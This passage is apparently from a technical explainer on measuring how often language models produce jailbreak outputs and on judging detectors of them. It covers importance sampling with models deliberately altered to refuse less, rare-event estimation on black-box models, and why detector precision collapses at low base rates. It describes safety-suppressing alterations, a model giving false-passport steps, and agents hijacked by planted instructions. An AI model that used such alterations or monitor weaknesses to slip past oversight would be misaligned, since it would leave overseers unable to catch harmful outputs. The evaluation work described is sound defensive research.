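where $r$ is the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful and $\chi^2$ measures how far its mix of harmful responses departs from the original's. Both alterations have $r = 0.5$. The balanced one keeps the original mix of one A to four Bs, so its $\chi^2$ is zero, while the lopsided one has a $\chi^2$ of about 3,200. With 500 samples its relative standard error is about 360%, hardly better than the 450% from sampling the original model, even though it fails 5,000 times as often.

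Evaluators usually check a batch by looking for a few weights much larger than the rest. This check misses a typical lopsided batch, because every harmful response in it has the same weight. Yang and colleagues point out that a batch can pass such a check even when the altered model rarely or never takes a route that accounts for most of the real risk.

Language models make the difficulty worse because a response's weight is a product over its tokens:

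$$\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \prod_{j=1}^{L} \frac{P(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{Q(x_j \mid x_{<j})}.$$

If the original model gives each token of a 300-token response a probability 2% higher than the altered model does, the response's weight is about 380. The altered model therefore has to produce harmful responses often while staying close to the original at nearly every token.

### How well it works on harmful answers

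Angell and colleagues altered each model's activations so that it refused less often. They chose the strength of the alteration by testing on a tenth of the requests and looking for steady estimates rather than frequent failures, because the version that fails most often tends to have the most uneven weights. Both steps require access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply the method to a closed commercial model.

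The researchers claim that the method can estimate probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 samples and generally matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. To compare estimates for harmful answers, they drew 1,000 responses per request from the altered model and 10,000 from the original. Most of the paired estimates agreed closely across the five models.

The comparison is much more convincing at $p = 0.01$ than at $p = 0.0001$. A request with $p = 0.0001$ produces one harmful response in 10,000 on average, and a count of one gives a 95% interval for $p$ from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. About 37% of such requests produce no harmful responses. Angell and colleagues left these out of the comparison, so the plain estimates for the remaining requests are too high on average. Even at $p = 0.001$, the expected count of ten gives a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The method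 may well be accurate at 0.0001, but plain sampling on this scale is too noisy to confirm it. The same judge labelled both sets of responses, so its errors could affect both estimates without causing them to disagree.

Jones and colleagues had mostly used substitutes for $p$, but Angell and colleagues estimated it for individual requests. Angell and colleagues pooled 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests and used estimates of $p$ for a random 30% to predict how likely the highest $p$ among $n$ prompts from the other 70% was to exceed a given threshold. The predictions matched the results well. However, the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting the risk from untested requests.

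### Rarer events and closed models

Angell and colleagues need harmful and harmless prompts to build their alteration, and some harmful responses to tune it. Those responses may be hard to obtain for a failure that happens once in a hundred million responses. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed training the altered model without examples of the failure. Their method, *iterative unalignment*, adjusts a copy of the model in small steps. Each step raises a signal that tends to accompany the failure and penalises departures from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty grows when the weights in the current batch become too uneven.

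Estimates near one in a billion were checked on events whose probability could be calculated another way. Most were of the form "this word appears somewhere in the next 50 tokens". At every step the model assigns the word a probability, whether or not the word is then written. Adding up those probabilities until the word first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every response, including those where it never appears. The reference values for the rarest events had a standard error of about 1%, far smaller than plain counting could have achieved.

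On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, the method used 128 responses per estimate. For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value, averaged over events. Training each altered model took another 38,400 responses. Including this training, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computation that plain sampling would have needed for events between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. The reduction was generally smaller on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters.

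The savings were also much smaller for events that could happen in more ways. When the event was three given words appearing in any order, the largest saving was a factor of 11. For three-word events with probabilities of about 0.00008 and above, plain sampling took less computation once training was included. A model can give harmful help in far more ways than it can arrange three words, so the single-word results probably overstate how well the method would work for measuring jailbreak outputs. Yang and colleagues did not test it on jailbreak outputs. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

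*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that avoids that requirement because it needs only prompts and responses. RareTrap breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The paper uses it to estimate how often a model gives an extremely long response, for example Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort.

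They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest responses, which set a threshold of 492 tokens. They made random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the new response still passed the threshold, until they had 1,000 again. The top tenth of this group set the next threshold at 1,022 tokens, and another round raised it to 2,243. In the last group, 23.3% of responses reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The estimate is the product of the shares:

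$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.233 = 0.000233.$$

The run took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have produced fewer than one such response on average.

Eshra and colleagues ran the method five times in each of four configurations and compared it with plain sampling. In every configuration, the average estimate fell within plain sampling's 95% interval, and they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered. Their prompts were 40-token strings generated from the vocabulary of a small model, unlike anything a person would type. Replacing that small model with another changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They therefore present the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of a deployed model's rates.

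Applying RareTrap to jailbreak outputs would require a graded measure of harm. With response length, the method can always rank responses by how close they are to the target, since 1,000 tokens is closer to 6,000 than 300 is. But two refusals usually look equally harmless, even if one prompt came much closer to getting an answer. If most of the first 1,000 responses tie at zero, the top tenth is arbitrary and the method can't start moving toward more harmful responses. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates. An evaluator with access to token probabilities could rank refusals by how likely the model was to comply, but the method would then need more than prompts and responses.

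### What a detector test gains

Someone choosing a detector needs to know how many jailbreak outputs it will encounter. Importance sampling can estimate $p$ for prompts whose failures are too rare to count, but a base rate requires averaging $p$ over the prompts people really send. None of these four studies sampled ordinary traffic. Angell and colleagues call doing so valuable future work and explain that they used prompts with a fairly high chance of failure so that they could check the results with plain sampling. Any error in the average changes the expected number of jailbreak outputs by the same factor. If the estimate is 0.0001 but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, a million responses may contain anywhere from 10 to 1,000 jailbreak outputs.

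Testing a detector also requires enough jailbreak outputs to estimate its detection rate. With 100 jailbreak outputs and a true detection rate of 80%, the measured rate will fall between about 72% and 88% in 95% of tests. Collecting 100 jailbreak outputs from the unaltered model at $p = 0.0001$ takes about a million responses, but an altered model that produces them half the time supplies them in about 200.

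Those examples may not resemble the natural ones. Suppose a detector catches every instance of answer A in the imaginary model above and misses every instance of B. In natural use B makes up 80% of the harmful answers, so the true detection rate is 20%. A test on positives from the lopsided model will usually contain only A and give a detection rate of 100%. The importance weights can correct for the difference:

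$$\text{detection rate} \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i\,h(x_i)\,d(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,h(x_i)},$$

where $w_i$ is the response's weight and $d(x_i)$ is 1 if the detector raises an alarm. With 500 responses from the balanced model, this comes out at about 20%. It can't rescue a lopsided batch that contains no B at all.

Harmful responses from the original model may also be more hesitant than those from an altered model. Angell and colleagues report a response in which the unaltered Llama-3.1-8B warns that making a false passport is illegal, describes its answer as educational and then gives the steps. An alteration that suppresses refusal might also suppress the warning, and a detector that relies on an openly compliant tone would then do better on the altered model's responses than on the original's. If the detector is a probe, the evaluator should also run each response through the original model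 before scoring it, because the altered model's activations differ by design.

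## Why most alarms can be false even when the detector is good

Suppose a detector catches 95% of jailbreak outputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless conversations. It runs on a million conversations, of which 100 contain a jailbreak output, so the base rate is 0.01%. The detector catches 95 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 harmless conversations. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

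The same detector at four base rates:

| Base rate per conversation | Jailbreak outputs per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Between 1% and 0.01%, the number of false alarms hardly changes, while the number of correct alarms falls a hundredfold.

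Researchers tend to test detectors near the top of this table. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for a related problem, AI agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in what they read. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each correct one. If 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

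### The formula and its inverse

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The numerator is the share of all conversations that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the flag rate. Since $d$ is at most 1, precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. Anthropic's exchange detector has a flag rate of 0.05%. If the base rate is 0.01%, at most a fifth of its alarms can be correct, even if it misses nothing.

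The formula is easier to use as odds. The ratio of correct alarms to false ones is

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

The first factor, the *prior odds*, is the odds that an output is a jailbreak before we know whether the detector raised an alarm. The second is the number we should multiply those odds by after an alarm, which is 95 for the detector above. At a base rate of 0.01%, an alarm raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 95:9,999, or about 1:105.

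If two detectors' thresholds and error rates stay fixed, the one with the higher ratio $d/f$ has the higher precision at every base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) confirms this for tools that detect invented citations. Their ranking stayed essentially the same as the base rate rose from 1% to 5%. At a 2% base rate, the best tools were right in about one of every 6 to 10 alarms. The most aggressive tools caught at least 87% of the invented citations, but fewer than one in 35 of their alarms were right. Picking citations at random would find an invented one about once in 50 tries.

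The tests by Mariaccia and colleagues supply both rates for real detectors of harmful prompts. Here the base rate is the share of prompts that are harmful, and the detection rates are for harmful prompts with attack wording:

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio $d/f$ | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 0.7% | 86 | 47% | 0.9% |
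| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 1.5% | 58 | 37% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 6.2% | 14 | 13% | 0.1% |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 79.5% | 18.9% | 4 | 4% | 0.04% |

Of these four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught the most harmful prompts but ranked third on precision. DeepSeek's lead over GPT-4 may be due to chance, since DeepSeek raised about two false alarms and GPT-4 about five in roughly 330 harmless prompts.

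Someone who wants a given precision $q$ can solve the formula for the false-alarm rate:

$$f = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times d \times \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If 0.01% of conversations are harmful and the detector catches 95% of them, the false alarm rate $f$ has to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in 10,500 harmless conversations, for half the alarms to be correct. For nine in ten to be correct, $f$ has to be about one in 95,000.

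Small tests can't show that a detector meets such a requirement. By the $3/n$ rule from the last section, an evaluator would need to test about 31,500 harmless conversations with no false alarms to put a 95% upper bound of 0.0095% on $f$. Mariaccia and colleagues recorded a false-alarm rate of 0.0% for LLM Guard, but they used only about 330 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 0.9%. If it were, and the base rate were 0.01%, about 99% of LLM Guard's alarms would be false, even for the attack wording it recognises best.

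### Where the argument comes from

People often judge how likely something is by how well the evidence fits it, and neglect how common it is. Psychologists call this the *base-rate fallacy*. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents, cites Kahneman and Tversky (1973) on the fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel (1980).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought the idea to computer security. It begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy is to expect a chance near 99%.

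Intrusion detection is the automatic search of a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson published a longer version of his argument in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed:

- a site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which produces a million log records a day;
- two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 20 in a million, or 0.002%;
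- one security officer, who probably has other duties;
- an officer who will tolerate false alarms as long as they make up no more than about half of the total.

Grouping the records into tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer gets an average of two correct alarms and one false one a day, so precision is about 66%. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces precision to 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two correct ones, so precision is 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms, and less on how well it recognises intrusions.

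He then compared this requirement with published tests. Several systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, while a few came close to meeting it. Erbacher (2022) returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and called for researchers to analyse false alarms as closely as correct ones.

Axelsson had no measurements to support his base rate and called his probabilities subjective. He based his estimate of how many false alarms people tolerate on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on security staff. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. He also wrote that showing detectors cannot meet this standard would take as much work as showing that they can.

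### Applying it to jailbreak outputs

The argument has four premises when applied to a chatbot:

1. Jailbreak outputs are a tiny share of its responses.
2. Harmless traffic is vast.
3. The detector's two error rates are the same in use as in the test.
4. False alarms cost something.

Rarity and fixed error rates are enough to make precision low. Volume and cost determine how much that matters.

There is fairly good evidence that harmful completions are rare in ordinary traffic. If the true base rate is the 27 per 100,000 responses that OpenAI's grader found for GPT-5.4, a detector that catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would be correct in about 2.5% of its alarms. *PreAct-Bench* uses a base rate of 8%, which is about 300 times higher. At that rate, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of both harmful and harmless cases is correct in 44% of its alarms.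 The 8% is the rate of malicious user queries, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that misbehaviour by the model has a different rate.

A detector has the same precision on a service with 1,000 conversations a day as on one with a million, if the rates are the same. At a base rate of 0.01%, though, the smaller service gets about ten false alarms a day, which one person could read, while the larger one gets about 10,000. Axelsson believed, but did not test, that even a few alarms a day would teach an officer to ignore them if most were false.

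The premise about error rates is the weakest, because a false-alarm rate is an average over whichever harmless cases the evaluator used. The agent detector from Abbasi and colleagues flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of a set chosen to be hard. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% if every harmless session was ordinary and 3.9% if every one was hard. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a detector of machine-written text, with its threshold set for 1% false alarms on benchmark text. The detector flagged 4.5% of older English-only web pages and 28.5% of older bilingual ones, though the method somewhat overstates false alarms. The detection rate may also change if the jailbreak outputs that remain after safety training are harder to recognise.

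The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. Blocking a harmless answer affects the user at once, while an entry in a log has almost no effect until someone reads it. Reading many false alarms can make people worse at responding to correct ones. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They describe how the tedious work of checking alarms can lead to burnout and then desensitisation. They also recount the 2013 break-in at the retailer Target, where a new detection tool raised a correct alarm, one team passed it on and a second team ignored it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the second team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but one case can't show that earlier false alarms were the reason.

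### The odds for one user

A base rate of 0.01% describes a conversation picked at random from all traffic. A reviewer usually knows more about a particular alarm, such as which account it came from and whether the prompt contains a known jailbreak text. The relevant prior is then the rate among conversations with the same features, which may be far higher. Suppose one in six conversations that begin with a certain jailbreak text leads to a jailbreak output. The imaginary detector's alarms on those conversations would be about 95% correct, assuming its error rates were the same there. But if the detector raised the alarm because it recognised the jailbreak text, the alarm adds much less evidence, because the prior already accounts for that text.

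An account's history can change the prior just as much. Suppose one account in 2,000 belongs to an attacker, and one in five of an attacker's conversations contains a jailbreak output. Ordinary accounts produce none, and every account has the same number of conversations. The base rate over all traffic is again 0.01%, since $1/2000 \times 1/5 = 0.0001$. The detector flags 1% of an ordinary user's conversations and 19.8% of an attacker's, because $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.198$.

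One account now sets off three alarms in its first ten conversations. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the account is an attacker's by $0.198/0.01 = 19.8$. Each conversation without an alarm multiplies them by $0.802/0.99 = 0.81$. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,999, the result is

$$\frac{1}{1999} \times 19.8^3 \times 0.81^7 \approx 0.89,$$

which is a probability of about 47%. The next conversation from this account has about a 9% chance of containing a jailbreak output, and an alarm on it would be correct about 91% of the time. For a conversation picked at random, the same alarm would be correct 0.9% of the time.

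The multiplication is valid only if one false alarm on an ordinary account doesn't make the next more likely. In practice, false alarms often share a cause. Suppose 2% of ordinary accounts belong to people like malware analysts, whose legitimate work sets off the detector in 40% of their conversations, and everyone else has a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. The average over ordinary accounts is still 1%, so a standard test would give the same result as if every ordinary account had a 1% rate.

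For any particular order of three alarms and seven conversations without one, the probabilities are now:

- for an attacker's account, $0.198^3 \times 0.802^7 \approx 0.00166$;
- for an ordinary account, $0.02 \times 0.4^3 \times 0.6^7 \approx 0.000036$, nearly all of it from the analysts.

The three alarms and seven quiet conversations now multiply the odds that the account is an attacker's by about 46, compared with nearly 1,800 in the first calculation. The probability that it is an attacker's is about 2%, and the next alarm would be correct about 1% of the time. A reviewer who suspended the account after three alarms would almost certainly be suspending an analyst. To interpret a third alarm, the reviewer needs to know how false alarms are spread across accounts, not just the average false-alarm rate.

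Alahmadi and colleagues found that security staff attributed most of their false alarms to *benign triggers*, in which the tool correctly detects what it was designed to find but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. Their example is an outdated version of Java that a company keeps for its older systems. The tool can keep raising that alarm for as long as the company keeps the software, and the repeated alarms add no evidence of an intrusion.

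### Whether low precision makes a detector useless

A detector whose alarms are 99% false can still save a great deal of searching, though it would be useless as the sole ground for banning people. In the opening example, a reviewer who reads the 10,094 flagged conversations finds 95 of the 100 jailbreak outputs, while reading the same number at random would turn up one on average. Among the conversations that the detector does not flag, about one in 198,000 contains a jailbreak output.

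*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case from real security data. One operations centre received 115 million alerts over four years, at 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, yet the centre could detect most such attacks within the same day. The 11 successful attacks had roughly 1,000 alerts each on average, and staff needed to notice only one per attack. But the alerts did not arrive marked as belonging to successful attacks, and the investigation after an attack took 53 days on average.

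The share of alarms that are false also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Of the alerts, 27% came from attacks that failed and 49% were benign triggers. A centre that wanted to know about every attempt would count the 27% as correct. Similarly, an alarm on a refused jailbreak attempt may be useful as a warning about the account.

A reviewer can also choose when to act, rather than acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait after a signal before acting against a user. In simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than several common policies, including acting after a fixed number of signals.

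The reply is right about a detector whose detection rate $d$ is close to its false-alarm rate $f$, because its alarms hardly change the odds. The most aggressive citation checkers in *HALLMARK* have a ratio $d/f$ near 1. The reply is also right when nobody reads the alarms.

When jailbreak outputs are rare, a detector is nearly always right when it raises no alarm, which Axelsson calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse. This is not evidence that the detector is good, because at a base rate of 0.01%, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of conversations correctly.

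## Which scores change with the base rate and which do not

A detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time when 0.01% of conversations contain a jailbreak output, but only 50% of the time on a balanced test set, where half of them do. Accuracy therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, and so do several other scores that researchers publish.

The table gives a hypothetical detector's results on three sets of conversations that differ only in their base rate. The detector's scores for harmless conversations follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores for conversations with a jailbreak output follow the same curve centred on 3. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) uses this pair of curves to simulate an "excellent" classifier. With a threshold of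 2.33, the detector flags 1% of harmless conversations and 75% of harmful ones.

| Score | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 43% | 0.7% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.015 |
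| PR-AUC | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.15 |

The detection rate depends only on harmful conversations, and the false-alarm rate depends only on harmless ones. If the number of harmless conversations doubles, the number of false alarms doubles too, so the false-alarm rate stays the same. Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC depend only on these two rates, so they don't change either. The scores in the lower half of the table combine counts from both groups, so they change with the base rate.

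### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the detector classifies correctly. With base rate $\pi$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, it equals

$$\pi d + (1-\pi)(1-f).$$

As $\pi$ shrinks, accuracy approaches $1-f$ and the detection rate hardly affects it. In the table, accuracy rises from 87% to 99.0% while precision falls sharply. Saito and Rehmsmeier give an example in which accuracy stays at 60% although the share of positives falls from a half to a quarter, because their classifier correctly classifies 60% of the positives and 60% of the negatives. If those two percentages differ, accuracy changes with the share of positives.

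Balanced accuracy, $(d + 1 - f)/2$, is the average of the detection rate and the percentage of harmless conversations that raise no alarm. It doesn't change with the base rate, but it can still lead to a bad choice of threshold. Lowering the imaginary detector's threshold to 1.5 raises the detection rate to 93% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%, so balanced accuracy improves from 87% to 93%. In a million conversations with a base rate of 0.01%, the lower threshold adds about 18 correct alarms and 57,000 false ones.

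F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times d}{\text{precision} + d}.$$

F1 changes with the base rate because precision does, and this can change which threshold scores better. Suppose the operator raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.01%, which lowers the detection rate to 24%. On the balanced set, F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.38. At a base rate of 0.01%, it rises from 0.015 to 0.21. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show the same reversal between different classifiers. They recommend plotting F1 against the base rate, partly because researchers could otherwise pick the base rate at which their own method wins.

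Even a useless detector can get a respectable F1 on balanced data. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that flags everything as a baseline. This detector's F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the base rate, so it scores 0.67 at a base rate of 50% and 0.0002 at 0.01%.

### Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

To measure this score, an evaluator finds the threshold that a chosen share of harmless conversations exceeds, then reports the share of harmful conversations above it. For the imaginary detector:

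| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Detection rate | Precision at base rate 1% | Precision at base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 43% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 82% | 4.4% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% | 96% | 19% |

The base rate doesn't affect the detection rates in this table, but it affects which threshold an operator can use. If at least half of all alarms must be correct, the detector can catch 71% of jailbreak outputs at a base rate of 1%, but only about 10% at a base rate of 0.01%. If the operator keeps raising the threshold as jailbreak outputs become rarer, the detection rate falls, even though the outputs in this example are exactly as easy to recognise as before. Comparing detection rates at the same false-alarm rate avoids mistaking the effect of a higher threshold for a change in the outputs.

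### The two areas

A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. For the two bell curves, the harmful score minus the harmless score has mean 3 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the area is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.983$ whatever the base rate, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

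False-alarm rates above 1% take up 99% of the horizontal axis of a ROC plot. At a base rate of 0.01%, at least 99% of alarms are false at every threshold in that range. Brabec and colleagues object to ROC-AUC under heavy imbalance because thresholds that nobody would use can determine most of its value.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, and the area under it, PR-AUC, is the average precision over all detection rates from 0 to 1. A random detector flags conversations at random, so its expected precision at every threshold equals the base rate $\pi$. Its PR-AUC is therefore also about $\pi$, which is 0.5 on a balanced test and 0.0001 at a base rate of 0.01%.

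Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, calculate the lowest possible PR-AUC, which belongs to a detector that ranks every harmless case above every harmful one:

$$1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}.$$

The lowest possible area under the precision-recall curve is 0.005 at a base rate of 1% and 0.31 at 50%, so the worst possible detector's score rises by about 0.3 when a researcher discards harmless cases to balance the test set.

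Ranking detectors by raw PR-AUC across test sets with different base rates can therefore put a bad detector above a good one. A PR-AUC of 0.45 on a balanced test is worse than random, while the imaginary detector's 0.15 at a base rate of 0.01% is about 1,500 times the random value. The same caution applies to comparing the PR-AUCs of Luo and Gowda's detector, which were 0.180 on one model with 16 harmful outputs and 0.051 on another with 4.

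A change in the base rate can also change which of two detectors scores higher. Suppose detector A ranks half of the harmful conversations above every harmless one and scatters the other half at random among the harmless ones. Detector B spreads all the harmful conversations evenly among the top-scoring tenth of the harmless ones.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC at base rate 50% | PR-AUC at base rate 1% |
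|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Detector B has a higher PR-AUC than detector A on the balanced set but a lower one at a 1% base rate, although neither detector has changed. Brabec and colleagues show a similar reversal in PR-AUC and note that people may not expect it from a score that covers every threshold.

Boyd and colleagues propose rescaling PR-AUC so that the worst possible detector gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. They say this reduces the effect of the base rate without eliminating it. It helps very little for the imaginary detector, whose rescaled score still falls from 0.98 at a base rate of 50% to 0.68 at 1%.

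### Converting precision to another base rate

A better way to compare results is to convert them to the same base rate. Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a formula that needs only the counts from the test. If the test has base rate $\pi$ and the new base rate is $\pi'$, then

$$\text{precision at } \pi' = \frac{TP}{TP + \dfrac{\pi(1-\pi')}{\pi'(1-\pi)}\,FP},$$

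where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correct and false alarms in the test. The fraction in front of $FP$ is the number of times more harmless cases there are for each harmful one at the new base rate.

Suppose a detector raises 750 correct alarms and 10 false ones on a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations. Its precision on the test is 98.7%. At a base rate of 0.01%, there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so the false alarms are multiplied by 9,999 and the converted precision is $750/(750 + 99{,}990)$, or 0.74%. Applying the same conversion at every threshold gives a converted precision-recall curve and its PR-AUC. F1 can be converted by recalculating it with the new precision.

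Some researchers instead discard cases until the test set has the base rate they want. Siblini and colleagues compared the two approaches on credit-card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. The formula gave nearly the same PR-AUC as the average over many randomly reduced test sets, without the repeated sampling. Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding cases because it leaves fewer for measuring the two error rates. It would be impossible in the example above, because a test set with 1,000 harmless conversations would need 0.1 harmful ones to have a base rate of 0.01%.

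Reported precision is often too optimistic because researchers have thinned the common class. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes researchers keeping every example of the rare class, discarding many of the common ones and reporting precision on what is left. It recommends adjusting the precision to the real base rate.

The conversion magnifies any uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Ten false alarms among 1,000 harmless conversations give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for $f$. Precision on the balanced test could then be from 97.6% to 99.4%, a narrow range. At a base rate of 0.01%, the range is 0.4% to 1.5%, so the highest plausible precision is nearly four times the lowest. The formula holds only if the harmful and harmless conversations in deployment are of the same kinds as those in the test.

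### Why a probability threshold fails

Some detectors output the probability that a conversation is harmful instead of an arbitrary score. Such a detector is *calibrated* if about 20% of the conversations to which it gives a probability of 20% are harmful, and likewise for every other value. When the base rate changes, the detector is no longer calibrated, even if it ranks conversations as well as before.

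For the imaginary detector, a harmful conversation is $e^{3s-4.5}$ times as likely as a harmless one to get a score of exactly $s$. On balanced data, this ratio is also the odds that a conversation with that score is harmful, so a score of 1.5 means a probability of 50%. Flagging everything above 1.5 catches 93% of harmful conversations, and on balanced data its precision is also 93%. At a base rate of 0.01%, the rule still catches 93% of harmful conversations, but only about one in 700 flagged conversations is harmful.

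To correct a probability, an operator converts it to odds, multiplies by the odds $\pi'/(1-\pi')$ of the new base rate and divides by the odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ of the old one. For a detector calibrated on balanced data, the correction to a base rate of 0.01% gives:

| Probability from the detector | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

If the operator corrects the probabilities but keeps a threshold of 50%, the score needed for an alarm rises from 1.5 to 4.57. About 70% of the alarms are then correct, but the detector catches only 6% of jailbreak outputs. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

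In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues tested these effects on 30 medical image tasks. They developed classifiers on balanced data and applied them to sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration got worse as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the balanced data no longer gave the best results. Temperature scaling, a popular fix that divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, was not enough. When the base rate for the imaginary detector changes from 50% to 0.01%, the correction is to subtract about 9.2 from the logarithm of the odds at every score, which division cannot do. Godau and colleagues add a constant as well as dividing, and fit both using an estimate of the new base rate. Their method needs no labelled examples from the new setting.

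Small shifts in the base rate may not matter much. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) compared text classifiers under moderate shifts and found that a fixed threshold behaved much as it had before. The differences between classifiers were larger than the effect of the shift. On one dataset, two of them had error rates of 7.9% and 20.5% on the cases where they gave an answer. A move from a balanced test to a base rate of 0.01% is far outside the range where the finding about fixed thresholds applies.

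Guo and colleagues found the problem in Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities. They tested it on 44 sets of AI failures, including jailbreak outputs. Jev ranked examples well in most sets, but its probabilities did not work as thresholds because their average did not match each set's base rate. They recommend using ten labelled examples to choose a new threshold. That may work when positives are common, but at a base rate of 0.01%, only about one in 1,000 random samples of ten conversations would include a harmful one.

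### The dispute over ROC and precision-recall

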